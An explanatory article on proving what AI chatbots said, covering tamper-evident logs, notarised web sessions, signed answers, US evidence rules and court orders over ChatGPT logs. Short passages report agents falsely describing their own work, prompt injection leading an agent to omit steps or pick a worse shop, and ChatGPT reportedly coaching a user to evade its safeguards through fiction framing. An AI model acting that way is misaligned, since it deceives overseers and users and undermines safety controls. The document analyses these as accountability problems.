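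To prove that chat A is in the tree, the company provides the chat, the hash of B, and the combined hash of C and D. The court hashes A, combines that hash with B's, combines the result with the hash for C and D, and checks that the final hash matches the timestamped root. The proof uses two hashes for four chats, and each doubling of the number of chats adds one, so a tree with 1,048,576 chats, or 2<sup>20</sup>, needs 20. At 32 bytes each, those hashes total 640 bytes. With a single chain of the same number of chats, a proof would need about 524,000 hashes on average, or 17 MB.

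In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a way to use such trees for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, proving that an event was present took about 3 KB, compared with about 800 MB for a chain. Their method can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so a company can't drop an old entry and publish a new root without being detected.

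This protection works only if someone asks for the proofs. If a company knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root. Crosby and Wallach therefore want people who add entries to pass the signed roots they receive to independent auditors, who compare them. The company could also publish its roots where everyone sees the same version, such as in a newspaper.

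The same work includes a method for deleting old entries without raising suspicion. Each entry gets a label when it goes into the log, and the tree's higher levels record which labels occur below them. A retailer could label every chat in which the agent promised money. If it later deleted its routine chats, it could prove that none of them had that label.

An older method, described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998), protects the entries that a computer wrote before an attacker took it over. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted second machine. After using the key to authenticate an entry, it replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. The attacker can still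 delete those entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

In a dispute over a chat, the company that keeps the log may be under suspicion. Crosby and Wallach's approach fits this case better than Schneier and Kelsey's because it never relies on trusting the log's keeper. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the computer keeping the log is honest at first.

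### Why chatbot histories are harder to protect

An ordinary log is a single list that only grows, but chatbot users edit earlier questions, ask for new answers, return to old branches of a conversation or delete the conversation entirely. They may also write on a phone and a laptop at the same time. With a simple hash chain, each edit would look like tampering.

Public checking doesn't suit chatbot conversations either. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works because anyone can see the certificates. Few people would accept a public log of their conversations, even if it provided better evidence.

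Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, say that existing chatbot platforms give users no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when. They point out that a sharing link often leads to a page that the company can change. Their own design, the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), works as follows:

1. Each question and its answer form one entry. The entry also contains the model's name and settings, details of any uploaded files, the time, and the hash of the previous entry. The server adds the entry only after the model has answered.
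2. If the user edits a question or regenerates an answer, the server starts a new chain from that point and keeps the old one. Each branch has its own last hash.
3. The last hashes of all the branches form the bottom row of a Merkle tree for the conversation.
4. The roots of all the user's conversations form the bottom row of a second tree. Its root, the account root, covers the whole account.
5. After each change, the server sends the user's device the new account root, its signature, and the hashes needed to check the change. The device starts from the last root it accepted, checks that the new one follows from it, and adds the user's signature. It has to store only the latest root and signatures, and not the full history.
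6. If the user deletes a conversation, the server removes or hides the text. It replaces the conversation's root with a deletion marker, which is a hash of a fixed label, the old root and the time of deletion.
7. If two devices have added messages separately, the server merges them and keeps conflicting changes as separate branches. A device must be fully up to date before it can delete a conversation, and the other devices must take account of the deletion before they can add anything.
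8. The user's devices compare account roots directly over an encrypted connection. If both are up to date and their roots differ, the server has shown them different histories.

The two signatures in the fifth step prevent the company from rewriting an answer without the user's key, and the user from inventing one without the company's. The design also guards against a server that withholds a message from one device and adds it later. The device checks the times on incoming entries and rejects any that the server should have included in the previous update.

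The eighth step could let a user falsely accuse an honest server of cheating. The procedure for outsiders accepts as evidence any two different account roots that each have valid signatures from both sides. But an honest account's root changes with every message, so a user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's as proof. An outsider should also let the server try to show that the later root follows from the earlier one.

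VCT relies on the user's device to check each change correctly, but the company usually writes the app that does the checking. If the app signed whatever the server sent, the user's signature would add little. An app or browser extension written by someone else would give stronger protection.

Two signatures also don't protect third parties. If a user and a company both wanted to change a conversation, for example because it showed that they had harmed someone else, they could sign a new version together. Xing and colleagues leave this case out of their security analysis. An outside timestamp on each account root would make such collusion much harder.

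### Sharing part of a conversation

VCT also lets users share part of a conversation. The server copies the chosen entries into a separate chain, and both sides sign its last hash. A recipient can then verify the excerpt without seeing the rest of the account, and the excerpt stays valid even if the user later deletes the original.

This would prevent some kinds of selective quotation, such as the few lines the Raines' complaint quoted from a much longer reply. The smallest unit in VCT is a full question and answer, so anyone who wanted part of a reply verified would have to show the rest of it. But a user could still leave out the exchanges before and after, because the new chain doesn't link to the entries the user didn't share. Anyone who needs to know whether an excerpt is fair should ask for the whole conversation and check it against the account root.

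The customer with the coffee machine could not use VCT as it stands, because it is designed for users who have an account and a key. For a single chat, the retailer could email the customer a signed and timestamped transcript. Proving that a transcript is unaltered without the retailer's cooperation requires other methods.

### What the prototype costs to run

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a computer with a laptop processor and repeated each measurement 50 times. Basic updates are adding a message, starting a conversation, creating a branch and deleting a conversation.

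| Measurement | Conversations in the account | Text per entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic update | None or one | Short placeholder | About 0.26–0.31 ms |
| Basic update | 100 | Short placeholder | About 6.8–7.4 ms |
| Merging changes from several devices | 100 | Short placeholder | About 18.5 ms |
| Basic update | 20 | About 21 KB | About 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Merging changes from several devices | 20 | About 21 KB | About 58.3 ms |
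| Extra storage | 20 | About 21 KB | About 0.9% |

These times exclude network delays, generating the model's answer and writing to disk. A user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice another 9 milliseconds. It is less clear how the system would perform with millions of users at once, or with accounts that hold thousands of conversations. The prototype recalculates more of the tree than necessary after each change, so a version that avoids this should be faster.

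The storage figure applies to long exchanges, since 21 KB is several thousand words. The security data takes up about 200 bytes per entry, which would add about 20% to a 1 KB exchange. It took up three times as much space as the very short placeholder texts. Even so, the security data for a million entries would need only about 200 MB.

### What an intact log cannot show

A log can pass every check and still contain false statements. If the agent told a customer that the return window was 60 days when it was actually 30, VCT would preserve the error. An unaltered record is often enough in a dispute like Jake Moffatt's, where the question is what the company's chatbot said, but it doesn't help establish whether a chatbot's medical advice was sound.

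An entry may also have been wrong or incomplete from the start. If the retailer's software displayed "refund" on the customer's screen but stored "credit" in the log, the chain would show only that "credit" had not been changed since. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control, because the computer will then log whatever the attacker wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a later email in which Kelsey repeats the warning that such logs work only if the machine records events accurately when it writes them.

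Missing entries are a harder problem. A chain with an outside timestamp reveals when an entry has been removed, but not when an event was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because it can protect only the events that reach the recorder. VCT has a small gap of this kind by design, since it doesn't log the user's question if the server fails to return an answer.

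*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit by comparing two situations in which a company submits exactly the same signed entries. In one, its agent did nothing else. In the other, the agent also did something forbidden, which the company left out. The signatures and hashes are identical, so no one can distinguish the two situations by checking them.

Proving that an agent did something is therefore much easier than proving that it didn't. One signed message is enough for the customer to prove that the retailer's agent promised a refund. To prove that the agent never made such a promise, the retailer needs more than an intact log with no such message in it. Someone other than the retailer must also be able to confirm that every message went into the log.

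### Why an agent should not write its own official record

An agent that acts through tools can write a fluent report of its work that is wrong. It may say it sent a refund when the payment failed. If it follows instructions hidden in a web page, it could also follow one to leave a step out of its report. Hashing the report would only show that nobody changed it afterwards.

The problem extends to the harness, the software that runs the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while comparing it with a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The test was small, and the researchers chose the errors. The result is still what one would expect, because the chain covered whatever the harness supplied and had no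 separate record to check it against.

A separate program should therefore record what the agent does, at a point the agent can't bypass. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) implements such a system for agents on personal computers. The agent has to send each action through a small trusted program, which checks whether the agent has permission and records the action in a Merkle tree. With 10,000 entries, a proof that an entry is in the tree takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. aiAuthZ goes further by keeping the log on a separate computer and giving the agent no access to the keys.

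Someone with full administrator rights on the computer could still defeat Zhang's system by stopping the recording program, editing the stored entries and rebuilding the tree. Zhang leaves defenses against this to future work, which would use special hardware and outside copies of the tree's root. The threat matters most when users keep the official log on their own machines and want to rely on it against a company.

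For the refund, the payment company's record already serves as an outside log. If the retailer's log shows a request for the $180 and the payment company's record doesn't, one of the two is wrong or incomplete, even if the hashes in both are valid.

### Is a hash still personal data after deletion?

After a user deletes a conversation, VCT keeps the old root and the deletion marker, which reveal that the conversation existed and when the user deleted it. They may also reveal something about the content, because anyone who can guess the text can test the guess. Suppose a retailer's agent announces every refund in the same sentence, changing only the amount, and the retailer keeps a plain hash of that sentence after deleting the chat. Someone who knows the wording could hash it with every amount from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matches.

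The closest official guidance is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), finalised in July. A blockchain is a log of linked hashes shared by many computers. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines treat a hash of personal data as personal data. The EDPB also warns that a plain hash generally doesn't protect confidentiality well enough on a public blockchain. The guidelines apply to a chatbot company's own log mostly by analogy, since blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself are partly outside their scope.

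Whether a hash is personal data may depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data without names can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. A timestamp service that receives only a root therefore has a good argument that it holds no personal data, but a chatbot company that stores a deletion marker in a named user's account does not. The board's draft guidelines on anonymisation were out for consultation in August, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026). The final version may make this distinction clearer.

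If the marker is personal data, the company would have to justify how long it keeps markers as well as chats. That would be awkward for VCT, which relies on old markers to keep the account's history verifiable. Xing and colleagues leave pruning old records to future work.

A company can reduce the risk by adding a salt, a long random string, to each entry before hashing it. Nobody can test a guess at the text without knowing the salt. If the company later erases both the salt and the text, the chain can still be verified from the remaining hash, which reveals almost nothing about what the user wrote. aiAuthZ similarly erases the encrypted contents of old entries and keeps their hashes, so its chain still verifies. But it also keeps the outcome of each decision, which can itself be sensitive.

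A user who had saved the text and the salt before deleting the chat could still prove what it contained, but the company could not. The hash would not help someone the user had harmed, because that person would have no text to compare it with.

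## Can a user prove what an AI said without the company's help?

A retailer that could sign and timestamp its transcripts may choose not to, leaving customers with only what they saved themselves. That is often enough, because many companies don't dispute the text. One traveller had a screenshot of a chat in which an airline representative gave wrong information about a flight credit. The airline admitted the mistake and restored the $855.62 after NBC DFW contacted it. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) describes a Toronto dealership whose chatbot offered a customer about 7,000 Canadian dollars too much for his car. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after CBC News called. Most customers can't get a journalist to call, and a company that wants to resist can claim that the record is fake.

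### What a user can gather alone

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. A notarised transcript is a copy of an exchange with a server, together with cryptographic proof of what the server sent.

| Evidence | Main strength | How someone could fake or challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Needs no preparation | People misremember, and the company can deny the conversation |
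| Screenshot | Works with any chat window | Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking it |
| Exported file | Usually includes whole conversations, with times | The user can edit the text |
| Screen recording | Can show the web address, a page reload and the full chat | The user can record an altered page or generate the video with AI |
| Shared link | The company's own website displays the text | The company can change or remove the page |
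| Notarised transcript | Others can check that the server sent the text | The user may hide part of the exchange or collude with the notary |

This ranking is rough. A shared link is very persuasive while it works, because the company would have to explain why its own site displays the promise, but it proves little once the page is gone. An export is better than a screenshot mainly because a forger would have to keep many timestamps and identifiers consistent, and the company can check them against its database. The customer with the coffee machine probably has neither a shared link nor an export, so their best simple option is a screen recording of the whole chat.

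A customer's memory of a live chat was not enough to prove it in *DRN-5318835*, a 2025 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK banks and their customers. Mr W said he had disputed five car hire charges with the Royal Bank of Scotland in a live chat, by email and in a branch. He no longer had access to the chat or the emails, and the bank had no record of the email. The ombudsman saw no evidence of the chat from either side, did not treat its absence as a point against the bank, and rejected the complaint.

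A saved record can also fail as proof. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6066981* (2026), Miss K produced an email from Barclays acknowledging her claim, dated "Sun 05/08/23". The ombudsman pointed out that 5 August 2023 was a Saturday, thought someone had edited the 8, and decided against her.

The original email file might have settled the question, because most large companies' mail servers add a digital signature called DKIM to outgoing messages. A printout or screenshot doesn't preserve this signature. A customer who receives a transcript by email should therefore keep the original message and check the signature early, since companies replace their signing keys from time to time.

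### How US courts authenticate a record

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a record in a US federal court needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what they claim. This is a low standard, and the jury can still decide that the record is fake. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2023) list several ways to meet it, including testimony from a witness with knowledge, circumstantial evidence, and a description of a process or system that produces accurate results.

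For most users, the easiest way to prove what an AI said is to testify. The customer can swear that they had the chat and that the screenshot shows what they saw. The UNC School of Government's *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence* (2026) explains that a message's recipient can often authenticate it by testifying that it came from an account the alleged author regularly used. A chat window on the retailer's own website seems to be at least as good evidence of who sent the message.

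*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined 19 federal opinions that discussed the process-or-system route. The party offering the evidence had used that route in only two of them, and 13 mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge.

Testimony can be enough even when the other side denies the conversation. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) reports on a dispute over a telephone recording. According to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026), a man named Walburn swore that he had known the speaker, Burnley, for about five years and recognised his voice. Burnley denied having had conversations that would let Walburn recognise it. The court accepted the recording based on sworn declarations from Walburn and one other person.

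Courts have said little so far about disputed screenshots of chatbot conversations, so rulings on messages between people are the closest guide. In *Edwards v. Junior State of America Foundation* (2021), a federal court in Texas held that a user's screenshots proved only that he "took a screenshot containing what appears to be Facebook messages". *Do Screenshots Satisfy the Best Evidence Rule* reports that an expert said fake Facebook conversations were "incredibly easy" to make with online tools, but very difficult to make on Facebook itself. The court wanted Facebook's own data, but the user had deleted his account. Someone who expects a dispute with a chatbot company therefore has reason to keep the account open and the chat in it.

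Courts will accept a screenshot, but they want evidence of where it came from. In *B.R. v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024), a federal court in Virginia refused to authenticate screenshots of Facebook messages that came with no testimony or certificate. The school board had not shown who controlled the account, according to Page Vault, a company that sells web capture tools. HaystackID's *Satisfying ESI Evidence Rules and Admissibility Standards* describes a case in which a federal appeals court accepted Facebook screenshots that prosecutors had obtained through a search warrant.

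Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a live witness. Rule 902(13), in the text published by U.S. Courts, covers records from an electronic system that "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and, according to JD Supra, applies when the copy has the same hash as the original. Both rules require a qualified person to sign the certificate and the other side to get notice.

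These certificates help companies more than users. LexBlog gives the example of a computer's record that someone plugged in a USB drive. The certificate would have to describe how the operating system records such events and why the record is accurate. A retailer's engineer could write the equivalent for a chat log, but a customer who has never seen the system could not. The customer could hire a forensic examiner to certify a copy of a screenshot under Rule 902(14). A matching hash would show only that the copy is identical to the file on the phone, and a copy of a forged screenshot would match too.

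The rules may become stricter. Mitchell reports in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the committee responsible for them is considering changing Rule 901 because of deepfakes. A proposed Rule 707 would also make parties prove the reliability of some AI output, usually through an expert. The committee rewrote that proposal in May 2026, and it can't take effect before December 2029. Rule 707 should rarely affect refund claims, because the customer uses the chatbot's words to show that it made a promise, not that the words were reliable.

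### A genuine output can still mislead

Robert Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google for defamation over false statements its AI models made about him, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He also relies on the AI's claims to its user that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google argues that manipulative inputs produced the claim of bias. It also accuses him of "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objects that he hasn't given the exact prompts, according to Dataconomy.

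In July 2026 a Delaware judge let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed (Adams, 2026). At that stage she had to accept any claim that might be true, and she left the circumstances of the AI's "admissions" for later. Even if the transcript is authentic, the AI may well have invented the 2.8 million figure, because a language model normally has no access to data about its own audience.

Anyone saving a chat as evidence should keep their own messages and settings as well as the AI's reply, and should leave the text unedited. In September 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message because the translator had relied on AI and had sent the message himself, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026). A customer who chats in Spanish should therefore keep the original and ask someone independent to translate it.

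### How a notary can vouch for a web session

Browsers usually reach chatbots over a connection encrypted with a protocol called TLS. When the connection starts, the server proves its identity, and the browser and server agree on secret keys. They use these keys to encrypt each message and detect any change an outsider makes on the way. The customer can therefore be sure that the refund promise came from the retailer. But the customer can't prove this to a tribunal, even with a recording of all the traffic, because the browser has the same keys as the server and the customer could have used them to forge the promise.

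A notary fixes this by holding part of the browser's secret. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use a system called TLSNotary, which works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's software and the notary open the connection to the retailer's server together. Neither can complete the session alone. The server sees an ordinary connection and needs no changes.
2. They jointly encrypt the customer's question. The notary doesn't learn the text or which server the customer is using.
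3. The reply arrives, and only the customer can read it. The customer can't forge a different one, because that would require the notary's part of the secret.
4. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the content of the transcript without revealing it.
5. The customer shows a tribunal all or part of the transcript. The tribunal checks it against the commitment, the notary's signature and the server's identity.

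The customer can hide parts of the transcript, such as a password or home address. They could also hide a message asking the agent to repeat the sentence "Your refund is approved". A tribunal should therefore insist on seeing everything both sides wrote except login details and irrelevant personal data.

The notary has to take part while the session is running, so a customer can't notarise a chat after the session has ended. If the company still displays the chat in the customer's account, the customer can notarise that page instead. This would prove what the server sent that day, which could be useful if the company later deleted or changed the text.

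The notary must also be independent, because a customer who controlled it could forge a session. Grigor and colleagues suggest using a public service, dividing the role among several organisations, or running the notary inside a protected area of a processor. In their tests, the last option added about 12% to the total time.

### What the VET study tested

Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for cases where people trust the model's provider but not the host, the company running the agent's software. They report that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In the coffee machine example, the retailer would be the host. It would attach a notarised transcript of its exchange with the provider, so the customer could check that the retailer hadn't altered the model's answer.

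The researchers measured how long five models took to answer through the provider's API, with and without a notary. Each new question was 500 bytes long and each answer was about 1 KB.

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message | 32nd compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s | 3.3 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s | 3.7 times |
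| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s | 1.9 times |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s | 7.9 times |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s | 6.7 times |

Grigor and colleagues put the overhead at "typically under 3×", which fits short conversations better than long ones. By the 32nd message, notarised calls to four of the five models took more than three times as long as direct calls. In a separate test, a single notarised call to Ministral 8B took about 2.93 seconds, against 0.90 seconds for a direct call. The 2.93 seconds seems to include connection setup.

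The delay grows because each API request contains the whole conversation so far, but even six seconds is a short wait for proof of a $180 refund. The public notary in the study accepted only 4 KB of uploads per session, so at these message sizes the fourth request would exceed the limit. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB. A customer typing into a website may face less of a delay, since many sites store the earlier messages and need only the new one from the browser.

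VET can't force a host to disclose anything. The retailer could withhold the transcript in which the model promised a refund, or ask the model several times and present only the answer it preferred. The retailer could also reuse an old proof, because the system doesn't yet check whether a proof is recent. VET's guarantees depend on an honest provider and a notary that keeps its signing key secret, and anyone who stole that key could forge transcripts.

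### Answers signed by the provider

A provider could sign each answer itself, which would make the notary unnecessary. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add such signatures to existing APIs. The software making the request asks for an attestation and can include a random number to make the exchange unique. The provider hashes the request and the complete answer, signs the two hashes together, and attaches the result. If the answer arrives in pieces, the signature covers their order and number, so the recipient can detect a missing ending.

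AEX also deals with companies that change messages before they reach the customer. If the retailer's software removes an account number from the model's answer, the retailer can sign a receipt linking the provider's original answer to the version the customer sees. The customer would then know that the retailer had changed the answer, though not necessarily what it had removed or whether the change was reasonable.

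The signature proves much less about the model. If an answer names the model that wrote it, the signature shows only that the provider vouched for that name. It doesn't prove which model weights the provider ran, that no hidden prompt influenced the answer, or that the answer is true. Guan acknowledges that a dishonest provider can sign a false record.

Users also need the retailer's cooperation before any dispute begins, because the provider sends its signature to the retailer, which has to pass it on. Once the customer has the signed answer, neither company can take it back. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally, but it is far from ready to give customers receipts in a chat window.

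### Signed instructions for purchases

When an agent spends money, people may disagree about what the user asked for as well as what the agent replied. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with "mandates", instructions that the user signs with a digital key. If the user is present, the shop signs a cart listing the items and price, and the user signs to approve it. If the agent will shop without the user, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as the type of product, the maximum price and an expiry date.

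Suppose an agent buys a coffee machine for $240 and the user says they set a limit of $200. If the signed limit is $200, the user can prove to the bank that the agent exceeded its permission. If the signed limit is $250, the shop can prove that the purchase was within the limit. Neither has to disclose the rest of the conversation, which might include the user's income or the reason for the purchase.

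The mandate doesn't settle every dispute. An agent may draft it from the conversation, and a user in a hurry may approve $250 without noticing that they had asked for $200. The transcript then matters again, as it does when the user asked for a "quiet" machine and got a loud one. A malicious web page could also steer the agent to a worse shop, even if the purchase stays within every limit the user signed.

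### Transcripts that nobody can deny

Anyone who has a signed transcript, including a thief, can use the signature to show that it is genuine. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and outsiders used DKIM signatures to confirm that many were genuine. Mail companies had adopted these signatures to fight forged email, not to authenticate private messages for the public. Signed chatbot conversations could expose users in the same way, for example by confirming that someone had asked about an abortion, an affair or suicidal thoughts.

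Deniability offers limited protection, because readers often believe leaked messages that carry no signature. Deniability may matter more as fakes improve. Mitchell points out that parties can also claim that real evidence is a deepfake, which helps a retailer that wants to escape a promise as well as a person whose private chat has leaked.

Cryptographers have developed signatures that convince only a chosen party. In 1996 Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo described "designated verifier" proofs, which show that either the signer or the chosen verifier made the statement. If the retailer names a consumer tribunal as the verifier, the tribunal knows that it didn't make the receipt, so the retailer must have. A newspaper that obtains the receipt can't tell which of them made it. But the parties have to choose the verifier in advance, and a court hearing an appeal would have to trust the tribunal's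 statement that it didn't make the receipt.

Another option is a receipt that works only in a dispute. The retailer could add a random salt to the transcript, hash the two together and sign the hash. The customer's software would check the signed hash, send the salt to an independent dispute service and delete its own copy. Someone who stole the customer's phone would have the transcript and the signed hash but couldn't show that they matched. The customer would depend on the dispute service to keep the salt safe.

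Companies could also publish their old signing keys after a few years. Anyone could then forge old receipts, so a leaked receipt would prove little. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green urged Google to do this with its DKIM keys. Publishing the keys would not work for receipts that already had an outside timestamp, because the timestamp would show that the signature existed before the key was published.

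For most chatbots, it would be simpler to sign only what people are likely to need. A shop's chatbot could sign every promise about money by default, while a companion chatbot could sign nothing unless the user asked. People could still notarise web sessions without the company's consent. For example, a controlling partner who knew the passcode to someone's phone could open their chat history and notarise it.

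## When can courts, opponents and police obtain the conversations?

An opponent in a lawsuit can demand someone's chat history from that person or from the company that stores it, and police can seek it with a subpoena or a warrant. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to give its opponents 20 million conversations, nearly all from people with no connection to the dispute.

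### Twenty million conversations

In May 2024 the news organisations asked OpenAI for the chats related to their articles. In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) gives its account of what followed. The two sides agreed to work from a sample because OpenAI's compressed chats were hard to search. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to retrieve them and remove identifying details.

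In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the whole sample. They accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement, while OpenAI said it had agreed only to a sample that both sides would search. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported on 10 November. In early December Wang refused to reconsider because OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang then extended the order to a group of authors who are also suing.

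District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this lenient test, Stein had to decide whether Wang had made a clear mistake, not whether Wang had found the best balance.

The two sides disagreed most about relevance. The news organisations estimated that only about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations relate to their works. OpenAI offered to find those by searching for keywords and for runs of words that match an article, and to hand over only the matches. It proposed labelling the rest by type with software called classifiers, so that nobody would have to read them.

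Wang held that the other conversations were relevant too. OpenAI claims fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, partly on the grounds that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that logs that don't involve the plaintiffs' content could still help to test that defence. This is a good reason not to rely on classifiers alone, because the news organisations would then have to trust their opponent's labels.

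It is a weaker reason for handing over all 20 million conversations. A random 100,000 would be enough to estimate the share about news to within about 0.3 percentage points. Handing over those and searching the full sample for copied text would have exposed about 0.5% as many conversations as handing over everything. The search would have missed some outputs that interest the news organisations, such as close paraphrases. The news organisations also objected that negotiating search terms might reveal their lawyers' strategy, but OpenAI replied that both sides had already used such searches elsewhere in the case.

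### How well the safeguards protect users

Wang and Stein relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the order allows only the news organisations' lawyers and expert analysts to see the chats, and they may not pass them on without permission or use them commercially.

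OpenAI's de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. According to two sworn statements from the company, it isn't designed to remove private material that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. That material can still sometimes identify a person. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI cited this example against the Times.

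The risk of users being identified is much smaller when the recipients are lawyers under a court order. Ryan Kriger, a former attorney in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, told Bloomberg Law that he could not imagine them trying to identify anyone. But a user may object to strangers reading about their marriage or debts even if the strangers never learn who the user is. A protective order doesn't address that objection, because the lawyers still read the chat.

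OpenAI made this point by citing *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about thousands of wiretapped telephone calls. The court required the judge to weigh the callers' privacy and limit disclosure to relevant calls. Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Voluntary submission explains why OpenAI holds the chats lawfully, but it is a weaker reason to let a newspaper's lawyers read them, because the users chose to share them with OpenAI and not with anyone suing it.

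The users were not parties to the case and had no opportunity to object. Most can't know whether they are affected. If OpenAI had stored 20 billion conversations and the sample were random, each conversation would have had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 saved conversations would have had a 63% chance of having at least one selected.

When OpenAI asked for the Times's logs from ChatExplorer, a tool built on OpenAI's models, the newspaper's lawyers resisted, citing the privilege that protects reporters' work. Wang denied the request. There may be good reasons to treat journalists' records differently, but OpenAI complained that none of the orders explained why equally private chats by users outside the case deserved less protection. A court could reduce this imbalance by appointing a lawyer to argue for those users before it orders disclosure on this scale.

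In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in addition to the earlier 20 million, Bloomberg Law reported. The additional logs date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Stein has not yet ruled on fair use. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

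### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

The lawyers who received the 20 million conversations may not publish them. But once a party files a conversation with a court, US courts presume that the public may read it. A party that wants the filing sealed has to justify the secrecy.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a court in California to keep a mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, but she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company in California.

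Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused the defendants' request on 3 December 2026. The defendants had to show specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, and she found that they had not. She wrote that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. The table sets out her answers to the narrower arguments, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

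| Reason for secrecy | Who raised it | Corley's answer |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI | The reference was vague, and nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month |
| The continuing police investigation | OpenAI | The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it |
| The US Stored Communications Act | OpenAI | OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT |
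| Possible sexual content involving a minor | The plaintiffs | No redaction, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue |
| Advice on making explosives and other weapons | The plaintiffs | Redaction allowed |

Corley set the release for 8 December but excluded the conversations about weapons. The two sides had 14 days from the ruling to meet and work out a narrow proposal for filing those under seal. As of 5 December, the court had not released the conversations, and there was no sign of an appeal.

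Until then, the public depends on two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*. The September article reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had told Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The November article cited several unnamed sources. If the release goes ahead, readers will be able to check the quoted lines against the surrounding messages. The public still can't do this with most of Adam Raine's chats.

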